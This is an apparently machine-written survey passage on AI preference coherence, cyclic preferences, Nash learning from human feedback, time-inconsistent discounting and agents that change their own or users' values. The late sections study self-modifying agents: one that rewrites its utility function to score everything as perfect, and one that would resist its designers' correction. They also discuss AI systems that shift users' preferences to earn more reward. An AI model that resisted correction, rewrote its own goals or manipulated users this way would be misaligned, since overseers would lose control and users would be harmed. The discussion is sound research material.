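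Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test closer to the small-improvement test. They took 100 outcomes from the same set and used a language model to produce seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. Improving an option should never make a model choose it less often, but on average only 59.5% of the seven-step series met this condition. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could distinguish the improvements.

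Ajayi and colleagues call a failure intransitivity, but their condition amounts to strong stochastic transitivity. A fall in win rate from 90% to 85% breaks it without creating a cycle, and Thurstone's model allows such falls when standard deviations differ. A model that ignored the improvements would pass, because its win rate would never drop. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a simple Bradley–Terry scale than against an underlying order. They also cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of all the GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

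### Whether the context changes the preferences

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated software logs, none of which changes the model's task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task.

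The broad order hardly changed, and rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. A high correlation is easy to reach when the outcomes range from nuclear war to a gift of money, and finer comparisons were less stable. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

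This undermines precise exchange rates, such as the roughly ten American lives that Mazeika and colleagues found GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what an essay or script should say. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may reflect the design of the survey. Different changes of context can also have opposite effects. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models defended self-direction as a principle when the question framed it negatively, but gave it lower priority under pressure.

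### Separating preferences from mistakes

Some of the variation may come from errors rather than preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. Their utility function weighs the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the probability of action $a$ is

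$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta q(a')}} + \frac{\epsilon}{n},$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's expected utility, $\beta$ measures how reliably the model picks better actions, and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a lapse in which it picks at random. With two actions and no lapses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For longer games they add parameters for discounting, for looking only one step ahead and for repeating the previous action.

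The scale of the utilities and $\beta$ cannot both be inferred from choices alone, because doubling every $q(a)$ and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities. Abels and colleagues therefore fix the scale by making the sizes of the main preference weights add up to one.

Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B were tested on fifteen sets of one-off choices and three games with a scripted partner. In one game, a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, but the two players together get back more than one. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the one-off choices, and almost none in the games. Predictions based on preferences fitted to the one-off choices underestimated the models' own earnings even in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so short-sighted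 planning can't fully explain the difference.

Models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. This agrees with *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe later actions better than stated preferences do. But Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, and context matters so much that the gap between the one-off choices and the games could partly be a framing effect. They also point out that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't prove there is only one way to separate the two.

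### Majorities that form a cycle

Random utility models of the kind fitted above always imply an order over the options, because an option with higher mean utility is chosen more often than not over one with lower mean utility. A group's preferences may have no such order. Suppose one colleague ranks coffee above tea above juice, another ranks tea above juice above coffee, and a third ranks juice above coffee above tea. Two of the three prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to juice, and two prefer juice to coffee. Each person's ranking is transitive, but no utility function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to rank coffee above itself.

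A planner can still choose sensibly by using a lottery. Suppose the robot has collected these comparisons:

- Coffee (A) beats tea (B) 60% of the time.
- Tea (B) beats juice (C) 70% of the time.
- Juice (C) beats coffee (A) 80% of the time.

These figures can't all come from one group of people with consistent rankings. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the percentages would add up to at most 200%, but they add up to 210%. If everyone compared all three pairs, at least 10% of them must have cyclic preferences. The figures could also come from different people comparing different pairs.

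Whichever drink the robot chooses, another beats it. Suppose instead that it serves coffee, tea and juice with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against coffee, tea loses by a margin of 20 points and juice wins by 60, so the lottery ties with coffee if $0.2b = 0.6c$. Against tea, coffee wins by 20 points and juice loses by 40, so it ties with tea if $0.2a = 0.4c$. The probabilities must therefore be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, which gives $a = 1/3$, $b = 1/2$ and $c = 1/6$. Its win rates, counting a drink against itself as half a win, are

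$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against coffee:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.8)=0.5,\\
\text{against tea:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.6)+\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.3)=0.5,\\
\text{against juice:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac16(0.5)=0.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

No drink beats this lottery. No other lottery beats it either, because its win rate against another lottery is an average of its win rates against that lottery's drinks. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options. The theorem applies to a game in which two players each name a drink and the more popular drink wins. The game is symmetric, so each player can randomise in a way that wins at least half the time on average.

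### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Peter Fishburn developed a general theory of such preferences. In place of a utility for each outcome, it uses a number $\varphi(x,y)$ for each pair, which measures how strongly the agent prefers $x$ to $y$. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that $\varphi(y,x) = -\varphi(x,y)$, and it extends to lotteries by averaging:

$$p \succ q \iff \varphi(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\varphi(x,y) > 0.$$

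In the drinks example, $\varphi$ is the winning margin, so $\varphi(A,B) = 0.2$, $\varphi(B,C) = 0.4$ and $\varphi(C,A) = 0.6$. Expected utility is the special case in which $\varphi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$, and this form can't produce a cycle.

An agent can behave this way without having unusual values. Hazen and Bordley (1991) show that an expected-utility maximiser may act as if it had skew-symmetric bilinear utility if it is suspicious, meaning that it treats the prize attached to an event as evidence about how likely the event is.

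*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) uses these preferences to plan over a finite number of steps. It treats the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and solves it with a double oracle method. The planner starts with a few policies for each player and finds a mixture of them that none of them beats. It then searches all policies for the best reply to that mixture, adds the reply to the starting policies, and repeats until no policy beats the mixture.

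Finding the best reply to a fixed opponent's lottery $q$ is an ordinary planning problem, because $\varphi(x,q)$ is then a single number for each outcome $x$ and the planner can use it as a utility function. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) adapts the idea to agents that learn without a model of their environment. The method builds on fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In the drinks example, the best reply to coffee is juice, to juice is tea, and to tea is coffee, and the average of these choices approaches the unbeaten lottery.

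### Learning from human comparisons

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on people's comparisons between answers. They usually fit a reward function with the Bradley–Terry formula, which cannot represent a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit matches each option's total wins. Coffee's win rates against its two rivals add up to 0.8, while tea's and juice's each add up to 1.1, so tea and juice receive the same reward even though tea beats juice 70% of the time. A different mix of comparisons could change the rewards even if people's preferences stayed the same.

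Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a model to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, then search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game between policies. In practice, the method also keeps the policy close to the original language model.

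Later methods replace the opponent with copies of the policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers from one policy and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tunes language models by self-play.

These methods handle cycles, but they count comparisons without weighting them by strength of preference. If 51% of people slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer another, the unbeaten policy always gives the first. Weighting by strength would require a way to compare utilities between people.

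### Reconsidering a plan midway

Unbeaten lotteries also cost the planner something over time. Skew-symmetric bilinear preferences can violate independence, and a plan that is best at the start can stop being best later. Suppose there is an even chance that the kettle and coffee machine will be out of order, in which case the robot can only serve juice. Otherwise it can serve coffee or tea. It compares two plans at the start:

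$$\varphi\left(\tfrac12 A+\tfrac12 C,\ \tfrac12 B+\tfrac12 C\right) = \tfrac14\bigl(\varphi(A,B)+\varphi(A,C)+\varphi(C,B)\bigr) = \tfrac14(0.2-0.6-0.4) = -0.2.$$

The negative result means that planning to serve tea beats planning to serve coffee by 60% to 40%. But once the robot finds that the machines work, coffee beats tea by 60% to 40%. A robot that replans will therefore carry out the coffee plan, which it originally ranked lower.

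The reversal occurs because the formula draws an outcome from each plan separately, so it sometimes compares coffee under one plan with juice under the other, although the machines can't be both working and broken. As with the earlier order that had no optimal policy, no single policy is best both at the start and after the news arrives.

The unbeaten lottery has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot draws coffee. Before it pours the drink, it would rather serve juice, which beats coffee 80% of the time. If it switches to juice, it would then prefer tea, and if it switches to tea, it would prefer coffee. To benefit from the lottery, the robot has to serve whichever drink it draws.

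The failure also makes planning harder, because the planner can't simply work backwards from the last decision. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard if the plan is not allowed to randomise, but takes polynomial time if it is. In a special case called weighted expected utility, both versions take polynomial time.

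### Uncertainty about which utility function is right

A robot that is unsure about Sam's values might seem to need nothing new. It could assign a probability $p_i$ to each possible utility function $u_i$ and choose the option with the highest average,

$$V(x) = \sum_i p_i\,u_i(x).$$

Suppose a robot is 60% sure that Sam cares only about enjoyment and 40% sure that Sam cares only about sleep. The enjoyment function scores coffee 1 and tea 0, and the sleep function does the reverse. Weighted by these probabilities, coffee averages 0.6 and tea 0.4, so the robot serves coffee.

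Multiplying the sleep function by ten changes none of the preferences it represents, but it raises tea's average to 4 while coffee's stays at 0.6, so the robot serves tea. Adding a constant to one function would not change the choice, because it would shift every option's average equally. The choice therefore depends on the functions' relative scale, which the preferences they represent don't determine.

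Uncertainty about facts doesn't cause this problem. If the robot were unsure whether the coffee was decaffeinated, it would apply the same utility function in both cases, so the scale would be shared. The robot also can't recover the scale by watching how reliably Sam chooses, because larger utilities and greater care would both lead Sam to make fewer mistakes.

### Ways to fix the scale

One proposal is to give the best option under each utility function the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The two functions above already meet this condition, so the robot serves coffee. But suppose somebody adds salt water to the menu. The enjoyment function puts it as far below tea as tea is below coffee, and the sleep function rates it the same as coffee. After rescaling, the values are:

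| Drink | Enjoyment (60%) | Sleep (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tea | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Salt water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now serves tea because of a drink it would never choose. Rescaling over all conceivable outcomes, instead of only those on the menu, would remove this effect, but some utility functions have no best or worst outcome. Others have one extreme outcome that would shrink the differences between everyday outcomes to almost nothing.

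*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) defends rescaling every utility function to the same variance. This is meant to give each function equal influence, and a single extreme outcome distorts the result less than when only the best and worst outcomes count. The variance still depends on which options the planner includes and how much weight each gets. With equal weights, adding salt water to the options switches the robot from coffee to tea under this method as well.

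The robot could instead assume that a pound is worth the same to Sam under both functions, and compare the drinks by what Sam would pay. Suppose Sam would pay £2 to have coffee instead of tea if enjoyment is what matters, and £4 to have tea instead of coffee if sleep is. Coffee then has an expected advantage of £1.20 and tea one of £1.60, so the robot serves tea. This answer is definite and doesn't depend on the menu, but it does depend on the assumption about money. If a pound were worth half as much to Sam when sleep is what matters, the £4 would count as only £2, tea's expected advantage would fall to £0.80, and the robot would serve coffee.

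One method that avoids a common scale is to follow the most probable utility function, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests. This ignores the less probable functions and makes the choice depend on how finely the robot divides the possibilities. If it split the 60% hypothesis into two equally likely versions that differed only slightly, the sleep hypothesis, at 40%, would become the most probable.

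The robot can treat the utility functions as voters and weight each one's vote by its probability. This method uses only each function's ranking of the options, so, like a vote among people, it ignores how much is at stake under each function. With three or more functions, the majorities can cycle, and the robot again needs an unbeaten lottery.

Bargaining keeps some of this information. If $d_i$ is what function $i$ gets when no agreement is reached, a weighted version of John Nash's bargaining solution chooses the lottery with the highest

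$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}.$$

Multiplying one function and its $d_i$ by ten multiplies every score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. If no agreement means no drink, worth 0 under both functions, a robot with only coffee and tea to offer should serve coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The method requires deciding what counts as no agreement, which is less obvious for hypotheses about Sam than for two people who can walk away. It also violates independence, because the robot prefers this lottery to either drink for certain and would rather draw again once the lottery has picked one.

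Under Pitis's assumptions about combining objectives, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the robot must again use a weighted sum of the functions, but doesn't determine the weights. The robot could do without weights and rank two drinks only when all the functions rank them the same way, but this would give it a partial order and make no use of its probabilities.

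## Valuations that change with time

Time can affect an agent's values in two ways. Sam may want coffee in the morning and camomile tea at night, so the value of a drink depends on when Sam gets it. Or Sam may decide on Monday to give up coffee from Friday, but no longer care about giving it up when Friday comes. The value of Friday's coffee then depends on when Sam evaluates it.

Let $v_k(x,t)$ be the value that an agent at time $k$ places on getting outcome $x$ at time $t$. If the value depends on $t$ but not on $k$, the planner may need more computation but has no other difficulty. If it depends on $k$, the agent's preferences at one time can conflict with its preferences at another.

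### Values that depend on when an outcome occurs

Suppose coffee is worth 1 to Sam before nine o'clock and nothing afterwards. To express this, a reward must depend on the time as well as on what is in the cup. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe the general method in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. If a model's predictions depend on a limited stretch of the past, you can convert it into a larger model whose predictions depend only on the present state. They discuss predicting the next state, but the method applies to rewards too.

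Including the time in the state increases the number of states. If a kitchen has 1,000 states and the clock counts 60 minutes, there are 60,000 combinations. A planner that works backwards from a fixed end does no extra work, because it already computes a value for each state at each step. The increase matters more for tasks with no fixed end, where a planner could otherwise store one value per state.

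Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, studies goals that become less valuable after a deadline. Achieving a goal by its deadline $d$ costs nothing. After that, the penalty rises in a straight line until it reaches a maximum $c$ at time $e$:

$$\text{penalty}(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le d,\\ c\,\dfrac{t-d}{e-d} & \text{if } d < t \le e,\\ c & \text{if } t > e. \end{cases}$$

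If a delivery is due at noon and the penalty rises linearly from zero to £60 at three o'clock, arriving at one o'clock costs £20. Benton's planner can use this linear penalty directly or approximate it with a series of steps. The steps sometimes gave better results because they let the planner discard more partial plans early. The best method overall began with coarse steps and gradually refined them.

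These penalties don't make the driver's preferences conflict over time. The driver assigns the same penalty to arriving at one o'clock whether judging at nine o'clock or at noon. A single preference order ranks all the trajectories, so the planner can work backwards as usual.

### Preference reversal

Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the delay in days. If it can have £10 now or £15 tomorrow, it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the £10. Ten days earlier, when the payments were ten and eleven days away, their values were $10/11 \approx 0.91$ and $15/12 = 1.25$, so the agent preferred to wait for the £15. The two values are equal one day before the first payment, and the preference reverses on the day itself, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

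This is an example of hyperbolic discounting. In the general formula, which *LLM economicus?* (2024) uses to compare language models with people, a payment $x$ after a delay $D$ is worth

$$\frac{x}{1+\kappa D},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience. People show similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

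The reversal does not happen if the agent multiplies value by the same factor for each day of delay, which economists call exponential or geometric discounting. With a factor of 0.6, £10 now is worth 10 and £15 tomorrow is worth 9. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by a factor of $0.6^{10}$, so the £10 is still better. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) traces this to a property of the exponential function. For an outcome at time $t$ and two evaluation times $k$ and $m$,

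$$e^{-\delta(t-k)} = e^{-\delta(t-m)}\,e^{-\delta(m-k)}.$$

Evaluating at $k$ instead of $m$ therefore multiplies every later value by the same number, which can't change their order. Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

In 1955, Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind if the discount depends only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter generalise his result to agents whose discounting can change with age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

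$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

As the agent gets older, it can rescale all its remaining weights by the same factor, but it can't change their proportions without reversing some of its preferences. If the proportion between two future weights changes, we can choose two rewards, one for each time, that are tied under the old weights but not under the new ones. If we then slightly increase the reward that is worse under the new weights, it becomes better under the old weights but remains worse under the new ones.

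Strotz's result follows. If the weight depends only on the delay, it has the form $f(t-k)$. The condition for $k=2$ is then $f(t-2) = \alpha_2 f(t-1)$ for every $t \ge 2$, so each extra step of delay divides the weight by the same number, $\alpha_2$.

Other discounts are consistent if they refer to fixed dates. An agent that counts all rewards equally until a given date and ignores later ones never changes its plan. Even the hyperbolic formula is consistent if the agent always measures delay from the day it was switched on. At the start it prefers £15 on day eleven to £10 on day ten, and on day ten it still does, because the weights are still 1/12 and 1/11. The reversal occurs only when the agent remeasures delay from the present.

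An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead from the present can do very badly. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can take a prize only once, and the prize grows with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent counts only rewards in the current step and the next one. At every step it prefers to take the larger prize at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

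Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth in this way. Lattimore and Hutter think serious harm is rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that the loss, judged by the agent's first set of weights, is small if the weights change little in total from one step to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount, for example, can't cause much loss.

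### Discounts that depend on the state and action

Preferences can be time-consistent without using the same discount everywhere. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives a more general form of discounting from seven axioms about lotteries over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on past events, so the state may need to include more of the history.

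Four of the axioms are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The others concern planning:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: the agent is indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from the same state.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for after an action in the same way before and after taking it.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows a policy for more and more steps before switching to another, the utility approaches that of following the first policy forever.

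The axioms imply that the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$ is

$$U(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s',\Pi)\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Gamma(s,a)$ is a positive discount factor that depends on the state and action. This has the same form as the utility for memoryless preferences, in which the past doesn't change how futures rank, and dynamic consistency leads to it by the same argument. The discount doesn't depend on when the agent evaluates the plan, so the agent never has a reason to abandon it.

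Pitis uses the example of an agent walking forever along a cliff to show what a fixed discount can miss. The agent walks on one of three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time, but it can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. If the agent starts on the high path and jumps down at each of the first two steps, the utility is 70. If it waits one step before making the two jumps, the utility is 60.

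With a fixed discount of 0.9, each step on the high path must have a reward of $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, so staying there forever would be worth $-3/(1-0.9) = -30$. The same calculation gives −20 for the middle path, which wrongly ranks it above the high one. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* solves this in its supplement by giving each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Waiting one step is then worth $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$, and staying forever is worth $25/(1-0.5) = 50$, as required.

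The discount can exceed 1 at some steps while total utility remains finite. Suppose it is 1.5 on the high path, but the agent has a one-half chance of slipping off at each step. On average, each further step on the path multiplies later value by only 0.75. Bowling and colleagues show that if their temporal axiom allows any non-negative discount, adding it to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is equivalent to adding memorylessness.

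Pitis also proves that some fixed-discount reward always reproduces the optimal policy and its utility. But this reward can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. A fixed discount is therefore safe for an agent that finds the optimal policy, but it can lead an agent that doesn't to choose a worse policy over a better one.

### Ignoring, foreseeing or preventing a change of mind

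An agent that is not time-consistent can deal with its later preferences in several ways. Lattimore and Hutter give a small decision tree where the choice among them matters. At step 1 the agent can stop and collect 4, or continue. If it continues, it can take a quick reward at step 2 or wait for a later one. At step 1 it weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

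| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value of remaining rewards at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent ignores the conflict. It continues because it plans to wait, which is worth 9. At step 2 it changes its mind and takes the quick reward, so it ends up with a plan worth only 5 by its original weights.

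A sophisticated agent treats its later self as another player and works backwards. It foresees that this player would take the quick reward, which makes continuing worth only 5, so it stops and gets 8. An agent that can bind itself to wait would continue and get 9. A sophisticated agent would therefore give up as much as one unit of value at step 1 for a way to bind itself, but a naive agent would see no reason to give up anything.

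Both selves do better with binding than with stopping. The first self gets 9 instead of 8, and the second gets 6 instead of 0. Foresight protects the agent from the worst result, but it can still lead to a plan that both selves like less than another.

Some philosophers argue that an agent needs no lock or contract to carry out its original plan, because it can simply be resolute. But at step 2 a resolute agent would have to act against its present preferences, choosing an option it values at 6 over one it values at 9. An agent with incomplete preferences can keep to its plan without this conflict. Resoluteness also puts the agent's earlier preferences ahead of its later ones, which would be a mistake if the weights at step 1 came from a passing craving.

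*Being serious about non-commitment* points out that the later decision-maker may be someone else, such as a new government, who won't carry out the original plan unless the earlier decision-maker found a way to bind them to it. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can face the difficulty of quitting now or die painfully later. A naive smoker always plans to quit later and never does. A sophisticated smoker looks for a time to quit that none of her future selves would want to change.

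An agent that foresees its own later choices may have more than one stable policy. In the growing-prize example, the agent should wait if its next self will take the prize, and take it now if its next self will wait. The only two stable policies are to take the prize at odd steps or at even steps. The first yields 1/2 at step 1 and the second yields 2/3 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable policy always exists under their assumptions, but they regard the lack of uniqueness as another reason to use time-consistent discounts.

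### When a naive agent can be money-pumped

The hyperbolic agent from the first example can lose money if it is naive. Suppose it is due to receive £10 on day ten. On day zero, a trader offers to replace this with £15 on day eleven, for a fee of 30p. The agent values the change at $1.25 - 0.91 = 0.34$, so it accepts. On day ten, the trader offers £10 immediately in return for the £15 and a further fee of £2. The agent prefers the remaining £8 now to £15 the next day, so it accepts again. It ends up with £7.70 instead of the original £10.

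Every one of the agent's selves would count this as a loss, because each prefers £10 to £7.70 on the same day. The agent can lose even if it knows about both offers in advance, because it is wrong about what it will choose later.

A sophisticated agent foresees that it will accept the second offer, so it refuses the first and gets £10. An agent that can bind itself pays 30p, refuses the second offer and gets £15 on day eleven. A time-consistent agent can't lose this way, because it would pay to undo a trade only if it had learned something new.

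The trader needs the agent's preference to reverse between the two offers, and the fees must be small enough that the agent accepts both. With the hyperbolic formula, the preference between two given payments reverses only once, so the trader needs a new pair of payments for each round.

### Desires that grow until the agent satisfies them

So far, the agent has changed how much it cares about different times. It can also change what it cares about. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, describe a planner that has a desire level for each goal. After each step, it updates the level of goal $g$ by

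$$D(g) \leftarrow D(g) + 1 - \text{Sat}(g,B),$$

where $\text{Sat}(g,B)$ measures from 0 to 1 how far the agent believes it has satisfied the goal. The desire for a completely unsatisfied goal grows by 1, and the desire for a fully satisfied one stops growing. The agent adopts the goals it desires most as its intentions and plans how to achieve them.

In one example, an agent wants to see a film and eat a snack. Buying the snack first would make it late for the film, and it can't eat in the cinema, so it sees the film first. Meanwhile, its desire to go home increases, but it still tries to get the snack next because existing intentions take precedence over other goals.

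Without this rule, the agent might keep switching between goals. Suppose its desire to tidy the kitchen is 5 and its desire to tidy the office is 4.8. It starts on the kitchen and is halfway done after one step. Its desire to tidy the kitchen is now 5.5, but its desire to tidy the untouched office has risen to 5.8. An agent that always pursued its strongest desire would leave the kitchen half done. Rens and Moodley's rule makes the agent a little resolute, but the agent still drops an intention that takes too long to satisfy, such as getting a snack after someone has stolen its wallet.

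Growing desires don't have to cause a conflict between selves. Desire levels depend only on past events, so a designer could include them in the state and have the agent maximise a fixed utility function of that state, much as a homeostatic agent does with its needs. In the basic version of this planner, however, desire levels only determine which goal the agent pursues, so it doesn't plan around what it will want later.

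### Agents that can change their own utility functions

Some agents may be able to choose what they will value. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent whose every action has two parts, an ordinary action and a choice of utility function for the next step. They compare three ways for the agent to evaluate its future:

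- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, and predicts its behaviour as if modifying itself would have no effect on it.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self would behave.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose that, measured by the original function, playing properly earns an average utility of 0.6 per step, while the modified agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1. Suppose also that each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9.

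| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function because its later self will then rate everything as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, whatever it valued originally. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent judges the change by its present utility function, which assigns 0.6 to the current step and only 0.1 to each later one, so it keeps that function.

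Only the realistic agent reliably preserves what it now values. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster. They assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. The result doesn't rule out the agent faking its observations, as with a delusion box.

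Preserving a utility function is a drawback if the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function were supposed to change as it learned about people's values, it would want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A designer can avoid this second problem with a fixed utility function that already accounts for what the agent might learn. For example, the drinks robot's function could always reward giving guests what they like. Learning that a guest likes tea would then change the robot's beliefs but not its utility function.

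### Preferences that an AI system can influence

A similar choice arises when an AI system acts for someone whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the standard planning model. An action can change both the world and $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have.

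Suppose an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently doesn't want it to, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if he became one, he would want the system to keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compare two objectives that give different answers about whether the system should show Bob the theories.

The real-time objective judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step:

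$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still objects to it, and each later one scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, influencing Bob scores higher over any period longer than two steps. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly follow this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

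The other objective uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but gives the system an incentive to keep him believing them if he already does. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

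The two objectives correspond to the hedonistic and realistic agents. The first lets the system score well by making a person easier to satisfy, while the second prevents this by judging outcomes only by the person's initial valuation.

Adding $\theta$ to the state gives the planner Bob's preferences at each step but doesn't determine which of them should count, so it doesn't solve the problem the way adding a clock did for deadlines. The planner can proceed once someone chooses a utility function over whole trajectories, but that choice is the difficult part. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems harmful or good, depending on the situation it represents. The model alone may therefore not be enough to determine the right objective.

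Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either risks causing undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Planning over a shorter period can reduce some incentives to influence people, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

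### Combining past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher, proposes a compromise in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Instead of using only the present self's values, a person should take a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves:

$$U(x) = \sum_k w_k\,u_{k,x}(x).$$

Here $u_{k,x}$ is the utility function that the self at time $k$ has if the person chooses $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that self. The function depends on $x$ because a choice can change what the person later values.

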